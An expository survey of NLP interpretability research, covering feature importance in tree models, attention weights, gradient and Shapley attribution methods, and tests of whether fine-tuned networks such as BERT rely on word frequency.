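HAMLET is a term extractor that computes 152 named features for each candidate phrase and uses decision trees to classify it. In *Analysing the Impact of Supervised Machine Learning on Automatic Term Extraction*, Rigouts Terryn, Drouin and colleagues (2019) trained it on Dutch texts about heart failure and wind energy and tested it on Dutch texts about dressage. They used a single tree, eight levels deep, because it is easy to inspect, although a random forest was more accurate. The features include a phrase's length, part-of-speech pattern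 and frequency in the specialist texts, newspapers and Wikipedia. They also include termhood scores, which combine such frequencies to measure how strongly a phrase belongs to the domain.

The tree made 66 splits on termhood scores and similar statistics, 35 on linguistic features and only 16 on raw frequencies. No frequency column appeared in more than two splits. But the first split used a termhood score that compares frequencies in the specialist texts with those in newspaper articles, so frequency information was still at the top of the tree. Rigouts Terryn and colleagues suggest that raw frequencies added little once the termhood scores were included. Looking only at the columns labelled "frequency" would therefore make frequency seem unimportant.

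HAMLET found 56% of the dressage terms, and 55% of the phrases it extracted were terms. It missed some terms that are very frequent in the texts, including *hand* and *paarden* (horses), to which it gave a probability of zero.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Interaction of Recursively Used Feature Classes*, Hätty, Dorna and Schulte im Walde (2017) compared whole classes of features on terms from computational linguistics papers. They trained a separate decision tree on each class, using equal numbers of terms and non-terms. Their F1 scores are the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted phrases that are terms) and recall (the share of terms that are extracted).

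| Feature class | One-word terms | Two-word terms | Three-word terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over documents, such as TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Frequency compared with a general corpus | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Raw frequency and word length | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Part-of-speech pattern | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Association between the words | – | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Measures of the component words | – | 0.80 | 0.92 |
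| All classes together | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Calling every candidate a term would give an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, so several of these feature classes barely help by themselves. For longer terms, the most useful features were those of the component words, but many of these are also based on frequency. The tree for two-word terms split first on how specific the first word is to the domain, which removed phrases such as *earlier paper* and *general scheme*. Rules like this can wrongly reject terms made of everyday words. The tree for three-word terms rejected *first order logic*, much as a preference for rare words rejects *heart*.

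### Predicting how difficult a word is

In one SemEval-2021 language-processing competition, entrants predicted how difficult readers find a word in its sentence. Annotators had rated words from the Bible, European Parliament proceedings and biomedical articles on a five-point scale. Two entries were almost equally accurate, but their authors came to different conclusions about which features matter.

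Gombert and Bartsch (2021), in *TUDA-CCL at SemEval-2021 Task 1*, trained boosted trees on 7,424 columns per word. These included grammatical tags, frequency lists, psychological ratings and embeddings (the numerical vectors that pretrained models assign to words). The ten most important columns were all embedding dimensions. Together they received 57% of the total importance, with 25% going to the top one. The trees never used one of the word-frequency lists.

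In *CLULEX at SemEval-2021 Task 1*, Smolenska, Kolb and colleagues (2021) used a random forest with 36 features and no embeddings. The features included word frequencies from several corpora, syllable counts and the age at which people typically learn a word. Frequency was the most informative. On the test set, the forest's predictions correlated at 0.759 with the human ratings, compared with 0.762 for the boosted trees.

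Word frequencies and BERT embeddings seem to carry much of the same information. In cross-validation on the training data, Smolenska and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.713 from frequencies alone and 0.700 from embeddings alone. Adding the 76 most useful embedding dimensions to the 36 features raised the correlation from 0.7925 to 0.7942, which was not a significant improvement. So frequency lists may have scored low in the boosted trees only because the embeddings already supplied the same information. Gombert and Bartsch could not explain why particular embedding dimensions scored so highly, because a single dimension has no readable meaning.

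### Giveaway phrases in tribunal judgments

Linear classifiers are similarly transparent, since each feature has a coefficient that shows how strongly it pushes the prediction towards a label. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used one in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* to predict whether claims before the UK Employment Tribunal had succeeded. Its input was a short summary of each case, drawn from the published decision. Judges write these decisions after deciding the outcome, so the summaries can reveal it.

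The classifier's features were 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek, a language model, flagged 200 of them as possible giveaways without seeing their coefficients. The flagged phrases had extreme coefficients more often than the rest. For example, *claimant failed to* pushed the prediction towards a loss. Watson and colleagues then removed phrases and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other outcomes.

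| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Flagged phrases removed from the test texts only | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |

Doctoral students in employment law who saw the same summaries scored about 51. The flagged phrases are therefore enough for a fairly good classifier, but they add little to one that has the other phrases. Watson and colleagues take the drop of 1.4 points in the second row as evidence that the original model relied on the flagged phrases, but it is evidence of only slight reliance, despite the large coefficients.

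The flags are also uncertain. On a sample of 30 phrases, two legal experts agreed with each other on 73%, and DeepSeek agreed with one of them on 67% and with the other on 53%. *Unauthorised deduction from*, which pushed predictions towards a win, may only name a type of claim, which a lawyer would know before the hearing. Removing *claimant failed to* leaves overlapping phrases such as *the claimant failed* in place unless DeepSeek flagged those too, so the retrained model's input may still have included some phrases that reveal the outcome.

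Training on the flagged phrases alone is a version of an older test, the partial-input baseline, in which a classifier is given only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, applied it to entailment datasets such as SNLI, where the label indicates whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Both groups trained classifiers on the second sentence alone. These classifiers did much better than guessing on SNLI, so the second sentences must contain cues to the label, such as the negation words that annotators tended to use when writing contradictions. A poor result would not have ruled out shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as word overlap.

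### From the data to the network

Importance scores from a tree model, large coefficients, and successful partial-input baselines show only that a cue is available in the data, not that a separately trained network uses it.

Lai and colleagues measured the extent to which simpler classifiers and neural networks rely on the same words. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), XGBoost, BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The models classified Yelp reviews and single sentences as positive or negative, and hotel reviews as genuine or invented. For each text, the researchers compared the models' most important words. The SVM and XGBoost agreed more with each other than with either network, whichever method was used to score the words' importance.

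In one review of a burrito restaurant, XGBoost's ten most important words included six of the SVM's top ten, four of the LSTM's and only one of BERT's (*quick*). These lists came from each model's built-in scores, which for BERT are its attention weights. When the words were instead ranked with LIME, which works the same way for every model, XGBoost and BERT shared four words. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the scoring methods, but much of it remains when the method is the same.

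With the invented reviews, the important words for the SVM and the LSTM overlapped no more when the two models predicted the same label than when they predicted different ones. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a feature-importance ranking from XGBoost holds for BERT, even where both models are right.

### Comparing errors one by one

A network that relies on the same cue as a tree model should tend to make the same mistakes. Some overlap will occur by chance. Two models that are each 80% accurate, with unrelated errors, are both right on 64% of a large balanced test set and both wrong on 4%, so with two labels they give the same answer 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

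$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Rigouts Terryn and colleagues compared HAMLET with TermoStat, an older tool that ranks candidates by how much more frequent they are in specialist texts than in general ones. The two tools classified 70% of about 14,500 candidates the same way. However, both reject most candidates, so chance alone would produce 65% agreement, and kappa was only 0.162. HAMLET found 291 of the terms that occur only once, while TermoStat found 241. TermoStat wrongly extracted 320 phrases containing *paard* or *paarden*, such as *paard gaat* (horse goes), while HAMLET extracted 35. These differences show that HAMLET had learned more than a better cut-off for a frequency ratio.

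Both tools had trouble with everyday words, which made up at least half of the terms that neither tool found. One such word was *pijp*, which usually means "pipe" but in dressage refers to part of a horse's leg.

The same comparison would work with a fine-tuned network in place of HAMLET. The most useful examples are the frequency-adversarial ones, which a frequency-only tree gets wrong. Two models can also fail on the same example because its label is doubtful, which weakens shared errors as evidence of a shared cue. When Rigouts Terryn and colleagues rechecked HAMLET's 608 false positives, they judged that at least 217 could have counted as terms.

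### Swapping features between models

A network may be more accurate than a feature-based classifier because it has better features or because it combines them better. In *Explaining Translationese*, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) separated the two explanations by exchanging features between models. Translationese is the set of traits that distinguish translated texts from original texts in the same language. The task was to tell original from translated text in 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them translated from Spanish.

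BERT received the text itself, while the feature-based models used 108 hand-designed features, including part-of-speech counts, measures of how predictable the text is, and the distribution of frequent and rare word sequences.

| Input | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | SVM | 73.2% |
| Hand-designed features | Gradient-boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Hand-designed features | BERT's final linear layer | 72.0% |
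| Hand-designed features | Full BERT network, trained from scratch | 72.8% |
| Text | BERT, trained from scratch | 89.3% |
| Text | BERT, pretrained and fine-tuned | 92.2% |
| Vectors from the fine-tuned BERT | SVM | 92.0% |

Accuracy depended on the features and hardly at all on the classifier. The last row is weaker evidence of this than the fourth, because fine-tuning shapes BERT's final vectors so that a linear classifier can predict the label from them. In the fourth row, a full BERT network given only the hand-designed features did no better than an SVM, so the missing 19 points of accuracy must come from information that those features lack.

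Another experiment tested whether BERT learns the hand-designed features too. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues trained a network to predict all 108 features from the text, then froze it and trained only a new final layer for the translation task. This reached just 59.6%. An SVM on the same frozen vectors reached 74.9%, so the vectors contained the features but the new layer used them poorly.

When Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues let the whole network continue training, accuracy rose to 89.3%, the same as without the extra training. BERT may learn equivalent features from the text anyway, or fine-tuning may discard the features BERT gained from the extra training. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, partly because the two networks gave similar weight to the same words. But that similarity also fits the second explanation, since a network that had discarded the features would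 resemble one that never had them.

Part of BERT's extra information had little to do with translation. Attribution scores for the fine-tuned network ranked *Nicaragua*, *Colombia* and *Bilbao* among the strongest signs of a translation from Spanish, and *Stuttgart* among the signs of an original. Bullet points also counted towards an original. Other high-scoring words were more relevant to translation, such as *sagte* (said), a simple past form that translators may prefer to the forms German speakers use in conversation. The scores do not show how many of the 19 points come from topic. Replacing names with neutral markers and retraining would help measure that, and Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues announced a similar follow-up.

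Researchers could run the same experiment on term extraction. If a network given only frequency columns matched the accuracy of a fine-tuned one, frequency would be enough to explain that accuracy, though the fine-tuned network might still reach it in another way.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a transparent model that an analyst trains to reproduce a network's outputs. It can use the same features as an ordinary feature-based classifier, but it learns from the network's predictions instead of the correct labels. Its importance scores therefore describe which features are associated with the network's decisions, including its mistakes. The analyst has to check how closely the surrogate matches the network on new texts, because a surrogate that matches poorly explains little about the network.

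This is harder when the network is accurate. If it labels 92% of the texts correctly, 92% of the surrogate's training labels match the original ones, and any cue that predicts the labels will also predict the network's outputs, whether or not the network uses it. The network's errors on the other 8% are more informative. If it wrongly marks many rare words as terms but few common ones, a surrogate trained on those errors could detect the pattern, while a classifier trained on the correct labels could not. The network's probabilities also help, since they show which correct decisions were close.

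According to Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, earlier work on translationese by Pylypenko and colleagues (2021) fitted a separate linear regression for each hand-designed feature to measure how much of the variance in a network's probabilities that feature explained. Most of the top features concerned parts of speech, such as how predictable their sequence was. This suggests that the network relies more on grammar than the place-name finding does. The two findings are compatible, however, because a surrogate can only detect cues that its features represent, and none of the groups of hand-designed features covers topic.

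LIME explains a single prediction by removing random words from the text, recording how the network's output changes and fitting a simple linear model to the results as a surrogate for the network. Lai and colleagues applied it to all their models, using 1,000 altered versions of each text. They found that different models' important words were more similar when identified by LIME than by built-in scores, probably because LIME depends only on what a model predicts and not on how the model works.

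LIME assigns weights to words, so a high weight for *tachycardia* would not show whether the network responded to the word's rarity or its meaning. An analyst would have to collect the weights of many words and check, separately for terms and non-terms, whether the weights rise as Zipf values fall.

### Adding linguistic columns to frequency

Another approach is to start with frequency and measure what the linguistic features add. Smolenska and colleagues report this comparison for word difficulty. Frequencies alone gave a correlation of 0.713. Adding the part of speech, the text's source and the numbers of syllables and letters raised it to 0.764, and using the full set of 36 features raised it to 0.7925. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance the predictions can account for, which rises from 51% to 58% and then 63%.

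Little of that increase is clearly due to grammar. Smolenska and colleagues call all 36 features linguistic, but syllable and letter counts are surface features, and the age at which people learn a word is closely related to how common it is. Features that require grammatical analysis, such as the word's syntactic role and its distance from the head of the sentence, made the predictions slightly worse. Also, because frequency is added first, any predictive information it shares with later features is attributed to frequency.

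Extensive grammatical annotation does not always beat plain word counts either. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *StylOch at PAN*, trained boosted trees to detect machine-written text from the frequencies of several thousand items, including word sequences, part-of-speech sequences and grammatical relations. The trees averaged 0.897 across five measures, below the 0.922 of a baseline that used TF-IDF weights.

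If linguistic columns do improve on frequency, a network trained on the same data could gain accuracy by learning the properties they record.

### Predicting a network's internal geometry

Tree models can also predict quantities measured inside a network. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) used them to predict intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's vectors vary. They studied three pretrained models, Pythia, Qwen and Apertus, without fine-tuning them. For each short excerpt, they took the vector of the last token (a word or part of a word), found its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts and estimated the dimension of that neighbourhood.

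A random forest then predicted the estimate from 46 features of the excerpt. Of these, 43 described its length, parts of speech and syntax, and three gave the median, highest and lowest frequency class of its tokens. Domenichelli and colleagues compared this forest with versions without some of the features and with baselines that used only words or perplexity, a measure of how badly the language model predicts a text. The results below are R² values for a middle layer of each model, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

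| Predictors | Pythia | Qwen | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 features | 0.505 | 0.547 | 0.439 |
| Without the three frequency features | 0.504 | 0.547 | 0.439 |
| Without four surface features | 0.476 | 0.527 | 0.416 |
| TF-IDF of 46 frequent words | 0.274 | 0.323 | 0.258 |
| TF-IDF of 46 less common words | 0.221 | 0.269 | 0.199 |
| Log perplexity | −0.077 | 0.006 | −0.075 |

In an early layer, the number of tokens was the most important feature for all three models. In the middle layers, the proportion of common nouns and average token length became prominent. Excerpts with many common nouns and long tokens, typical of technical writing, had a lower dimension, while narrative passages with more pronouns and verbs tended to have a higher one.

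These results concern what the vectors encode, not what the models use. Even for encoding, the second row does not rule out frequency. Long words tend to be rare, so average token length can partly replace the missing columns, and three summary values capture little of the frequencies in a whole excerpt. Domenichelli and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot exclude every effect of vocabulary or frequency and that the features correlate with topic and genre.

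The word baselines are fairly weak, since 46 words cover only a small part of the vocabulary. The perplexity baseline probably understates what perplexity can predict. In Qwen's middle layer, perplexity has a rank correlation of 0.49 with the estimated dimension, yet a forest that uses perplexity alone predicts almost nothing. A forest can easily fit noise when its only input is one continuous variable, and a simpler model might have done better.

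## Attention and attribution in fine-tuned networks

Attention weights and attribution scores come from the fine-tuned network itself, so they give more direct evidence of what it uses than a separate tree model can. Both assign a number to every word in a text. The network computes attention weights as part of its ordinary processing, while attribution scores require extra steps, such as deleting a word and measuring how the output changes.

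### What an attention weight measures

BERT represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step in which information moves between words. An attention head, the unit that performs this step, first computes three shorter vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. To update word *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of every word *j*, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values:

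$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $o_i$ is the head's output for word *i*, and *d* is the number of entries in a query or key.

Suppose a network that marks terms reads *Tachycardia often recurs*, and a head is updating the vector for *tachycardia*. If the scaled comparisons with the three words are 0, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so two thirds of the attention goes to *often*. But the output also depends on the values. Suppose that, at full weight, the three values would add 4, 0 and 1 to the score for "term". The head then adds 0.09 × 4 + 0.67 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.60 to that score, and more than half of this comes from *tachycardia*, which has the lowest weight.

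Real networks are harder to interpret than this. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 sets of attention weights for each text. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other words, so a high weight on *often* in a late layer may pass on information that came from *tachycardia*.

### Where BERT's attention goes after fine-tuning

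In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) examined whether fine-tuning directs attention to linguistic categories. They fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and entailment, and measured how much attention each head gave to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. Some heads gave more attention to nouns and direct objects than they had before fine-tuning, and on one question-answering task some gave more to negation. These amounts were negligible compared with the attention to two markers in every BERT input, one at the start and one after each sentence. BERT's classifier computes its answer from the start marker's final vector. In the last layer, the start marker attended most to the sentence-end marker in four tasks and to punctuation in the other three.

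Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether heads with a recognisable linguistic role mattered. Two of pretrained BERT's 144 heads tended to link words involved in the same event, such as *he* and *agitated* in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head, by giving every word the same weight, did not lower accuracy on any task. Disabling certain other heads improved results by up to 1.2 points. Two heads that did seem important for sentence similarity and entailment gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences. This suggests that the model relies on word overlap, a surface feature, although the evidence comes from manually inspecting a random set of inputs.

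Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez (2021), in *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT*, examined which ordinary words received the most attention, excluding the special markers. They fine-tuned BERT to assign research articles to 22 fields and collected the words with above-average attention in the last layer, about 16% of the vocabulary. They compared these words with equally long lists from four standard methods of choosing words for a text classifier. The overlap was 60% with the words found in the most documents, 54% with those chosen by information gain (how much a word reduces uncertainty about the label), 43% with those chosen by a chi-square test of association, and 12% with those most specific to one category. The four overlaps ranked in the same order for two versions of BERT pretrained on scientific text.

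The method partly builds in this apparent preference for common words, because a word that occurs in many abstracts has many chances to exceed the average attention in one of them. Near the top of BERT's ranking, the order of the words was closer to a ranking by information gain than to one by document frequency. The most attended words for biology included *species*, *gene* and *cell*, alongside punctuation. But simple classifiers generally did better with words chosen by information gain or chi-square than with the most attended words, so high attention did not identify the words that best separate the fields.

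Newer work has also found attention weights uninformative about outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. When the word was very likely without the instruction, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.012 if the model obeyed and 0.011 if it did not, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The task is very different from text classification, but the result shows that similar attention weights can accompany opposite outcomes.

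### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) made the general case against reading attention weights as reasons for a prediction. They studied classifiers with a single attention layer. They compared the attention weights with gradient-based importance scores and often found no correlation. They also kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for very different weights that would give nearly the same output. In the *tachycardia* example, alternative weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.6 also add 0.60 to the score, with no attention to *tachycardia*. In one of their real examples, a negative review, the attention was mainly on *waste*, but weights that favoured *was* led to essentially the same prediction.

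*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objects that this search detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained network might never produce the alternative weights, in which case their existence is weak evidence about the weights it does produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones to see whether attention is needed. The second retrains the network with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary by chance. The third trains a complete network to keep the original predictions while using very different weights. The fourth gives the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. Alternative weights existed for some tasks, but they helped the simpler network less than the original weights did, so the original weights contained information about which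 words were useful.

The objection weakens Jain and Wallace's second experiment, and later results weaken the first. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that importance methods in general agree little with one another, and least on a transformer, BERT's type of network. A low correlation between attention and gradients therefore doesn't show that attention is the inaccurate measure. But Wiegreffe and Pinter did not show that the most attended word is the one the prediction depends on. A test by Serrano and Smith (2019), described in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), suggests that it often isn't. They removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision changed. It changed after fewer removals when the ranking combined each attention weight with its gradient than when it used the weight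 alone.

Both sides of the original dispute studied models with one attention layer. BERT has 144 attention heads, so the case for interpreting its attention weights directly is even weaker. Attention can still suggest hypotheses. If it falls mostly on rare words, for example, an analyst can use other methods to test whether the model relies on those words.

### Gradients and missing words

An attribution method instead uses the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input vector, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in that vector. BERT's input vectors have 768 entries, so the gradient does too, and the analyst has to reduce it to one number. Common choices are the gradient's length, the mean of its entries, and its dot product with the word's vector, known as gradient times input.

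Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline *b*, which stands for missing information, to the real input *x*. With *m* steps, the score of word *i* is:

$$(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b+\frac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

The baseline may be a vector of zeros or the vector for a mask or padding symbol. Other methods need no gradients. Occlusion hides one word and measures how much the output drops. LIME, described in the previous section, usually gives more weight to altered texts that stay close to the original. SHAP for text treats words as the players in a Shapley calculation and estimates their values from a sample of word subsets.

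These methods can disagree even about a very simple network. Suppose a network labels a text as cardiology if it contains *tachycardia*, *arrhythmia* or both. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is missing, and let the output be $x_1+x_2$, capped at 1. In a text with both words, a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Occlusion also gives each word zero, because removing one word still leaves the output at 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each word 0.5, since the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Shapley values also give each word 0.5, as does LIME if it weights all four combinations of present and missing words equally. An analyst who saw only the zeros might conclude that the network ignores both words.

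### Planted words and other tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct importance scores for a real network, so some researchers train networks whose important words they have chosen themselves. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented words into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word indicated the label. In another, the word indicated the label only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label. Adding these examples made each dataset 20% larger.

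The researchers then checked that the networks had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained the planted cue, BERT was at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The planted words should therefore have the highest scores. The table shows what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top for BERT on long film reviews.

| Method | One word | Word plus context word | Ordered pair |
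|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Small technical choices can change the results greatly. Taking the gradient's mean instead of its length turns the best method into one of the worst, and so does changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from mask to padding when one word determines the label. The results also depend on the network. For an LSTM trained on the same reviews, gradient times input found every planted word, while the gradient's length found only about half in the two-word versions. An analyst should therefore run this kind of test on the network under study before trusting any method. Even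 the gradient's length cannot show which label a word supports, because it is always positive.

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built *GECOBench*, a test made from natural words. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in a female, a male and a non-binary version, changing only gendered words such as *she* and *aunt*, and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Because the versions are otherwise nearly identical, only the changed words can predict the label. They graded each feature-importance method by the share of its total score that fell on those words. Integrated Gradients did best for every version of BERT, but most methods scored below 0.25 when only words for the sentence's subject changed.

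The two studies seem to disagree about Integrated Gradients because they measure different things. If a pronoun scores 0.2 in a 20-word sentence and the other words share the remaining 0.8 equally, the pronoun ranks highest, which is perfect by the first measure, but it has only a fifth of the total score, which is poor by the second. The studies also identify the correct words differently. Bastings and colleagues checked that their networks used the planted words, whereas Wilming and colleagues derived the correct words from the data. BERT may have learned gender stereotypes in pretraining and used other words too, in which case a score on those words would be accurate.

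In *GECOBench*, no attribution method for BERT scored as well as the covariance between each word's TF-IDF weight and the label, which doesn't involve the network. This covariance is the best guide to which words predict the label, but it can't show how BERT uses them. Retraining or fine-tuning BERT's input vectors moved more of the attribution onto the gendered words, which Wilming and colleagues take as a sign that some of the attribution to other words had come from pretraining.

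### How averages can favour common words

Testing whether a network relies on word frequency requires combining scores from many texts, and the usual ways of combining them can themselves depend on frequency. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) trained a logistic regression to separate reliable from unreliable news. They averaged the absolute SHAP values of each word and phrase over the dataset and compared the resulting ranking with the model's own coefficients. The two top-50 lists shared only 18 features. The SHAP list omitted almost all the names of news outlets, including *breitbart* and *cnn*. Of the 32 features that appeared only in the SHAP list, 20 were function words or combinations of them, including *the*, which ranked 6,557th by coefficient.

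Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may not suit text, but much of the difference could come from averaging over all texts. In a linear model with independent features, a word's SHAP value is β(*x* − *p*), where β is its coefficient, *x* is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if not, and *p* is the share of texts that contain it. For a positive β, the average absolute value over all texts is 2β*p*(1 − *p*). A word with a coefficient of 2 that occurs in 1% of texts scores 0.04, while a word with a coefficient of 0.1 that occurs in half of them scores 0.05, so the common word ranks higher although its coefficient is a twentieth as large. Averaging only over texts that contain the word gives 1.98 for the rare word and 0.05 for the common one.

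The formula also explains how the same word could be the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another, a result that Bašić and colleagues call impossible. When a word is missing, *x* − *p* is negative, so its contribution has the opposite sign. Bašić and colleagues also inspected several dozen explanations for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and again saw many function words, but a neural network has no coefficients to compare the explanations with.

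A similar problem affects *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a study of networks fine-tuned on very few examples. The study collected the ten highest-scoring words in each of 1,000 film reviews and measured their association with BERT's predictions. Before fine-tuning, BERT classified nearly every review as positive. Fine-tuning on nine labelled reviews raised its accuracy from 50% to 60%, but the words most associated with its negative predictions were common ones unrelated to sentiment. With about 100 reviews, accuracy was 85% and the leading negative words were *bad*, *not*, *no* and *worst*. The leading positive words included *great* and *good*, but still also the full stop and the word *and*.

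The association score here was the pointwise mutual information from the first section multiplied by how often the word and the prediction occur together, so a common word can outscore a rarer one that is more closely tied to a label. If the two labels are equally common, a word that makes up 5% of the collected words, with 55% of its occurrences under "positive", scores 0.0026. A word that makes up 0.1%, with 95% under "positive", scores only 0.0006. Function words also make up much of any review, so they will often be in the top ten by chance when the scores are mostly noise, as they may well be after nine examples. The study is good evidence that BERT's early gains did not come from sentiment words. It is weaker evidence that BERT had learned to use stop words, and it does not show that BERT responded to frequency itself.

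### Checking scores by deleting words

Researchers often check attributions by deleting the highest-scoring words. If the scores are right, this should change the output more than deleting random words. Chen and colleagues used a version of this check to choose their method. As they removed up to ten top words from each film review, BERT's probability for its original prediction fell by an average of 0.41 when they ranked words by sampled Shapley values, 0.08 with Integrated Gradients and 0.07 with attention weights.

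Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested four fine-tuned models on film reviews, news articles and software issue reports. From each text, they deleted the word with the highest importance score, the one with the most negative score or a random one. Deleting the highest-scoring word changed the prediction most often when they scored words with occlusion rather than Integrated Gradients or attention. However, this test favours occlusion, which itself scores words by how the model's output changes when they are removed.

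Deleting a word can also change a prediction for good reason, because it may change what the text means. On film reviews, deleting the word that occlusion ranked first changed DistilBERT's prediction in 17.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for random words. When Chen and Besenk kept only the edits that passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency, the rates fell to 1.7% and 1.2%. In a separate check, human annotators judged only 19% of simple deletions to be both fluent and true to the original label. A large effect from deleting *tachycardia* might therefore mean only that the sentence no longer names a disease.

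The changes that passed the checks did reveal some plausible shortcuts. Some models misclassified issue reports that no longer contained the word *bug*, even when the rest of the report described an error. A news classifier changed its decision about a story on European stocks when the text no longer contained "(AFP)", the abbreviation of a news agency.

### Why a word's score does not identify its frequency

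*Bug* is an everyday word and *AFP* is a rare abbreviation, but both had a strong effect, presumably because both appeared with particular labels in the training data. Word-level scores, including LIME's weights, don't show which property of a word was responsible for its effect. *Tachycardia*, for example, is rare, but it is also a long noun that names a medical condition, and BERT may split it into several pieces. It may also have been labeled "term" throughout the training data.

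Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, describe a clear case of a network relying on words because of their association with a label. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review with *book* was positive and every one with *movie* was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa. Its accuracy was 95.7% on reviews with the same pattern but 53.3% on ordinary reviews containing one of the two words. The words closest to *movie* in the network's vectors included *film* and *music* before fine-tuning, and *disappointing* and *flawed* afterwards. The sentiment of the words closest to *film*, which is also common and means nearly the same thing, hardly changed. A working attribution method would give *movie* a high score here, and an analyst who noticed only that *movie* is common could wrongly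 blame its frequency.

### Regressing the scores on frequency

An analyst can separate some of these explanations by collecting the scores of many words and fitting a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant:

$$a_w=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Zipf}_w+\beta_2\,\text{association}_w+\beta_3\,\text{pieces}_w+\gamma_{\text{POS}(w)}+\varepsilon_w$$

Here $a_w$ is the average score of word *w* towards the label "term", over the texts that contain it. Association is how strongly the word is associated with the label, pieces is the number of parts the network splits the word into, and γ is a separate constant for each part of speech. If $\beta_1$ is −0.1, a word ten times rarer than another has an average score 0.1 higher when the two match on everything else in the equation.

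An invented example shows why the other columns matter. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.6 to every word that was usually a term in its training data and 0.1 to every other word, regardless of frequency. If 80% of rare words and 20% of common words were usually terms, rare words average 0.50 and common words 0.20. Comparing words by frequency alone gives a gap of 0.30, but there is no gap between rare and common words among those that were usually terms, or among the rest. A regression that includes this association gives frequency a coefficient of zero. Chen and colleagues arranged their few-shot results by word frequency, which makes common words easy to spot but cannot separate frequency from the properties correlated with it.

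Several choices affect the result. The scores must be able to be positive or negative, so the gradient's length can't be used. Each word should count once, or the statistical model should account for repeated measurements, because a thousand occurrences of *the* still provide only one Zipf value. Mutual information is a safer measure of association than the *z* statistic, which would absorb part of the frequency effect, but mutual information is unreliable for words that occur only a few times.

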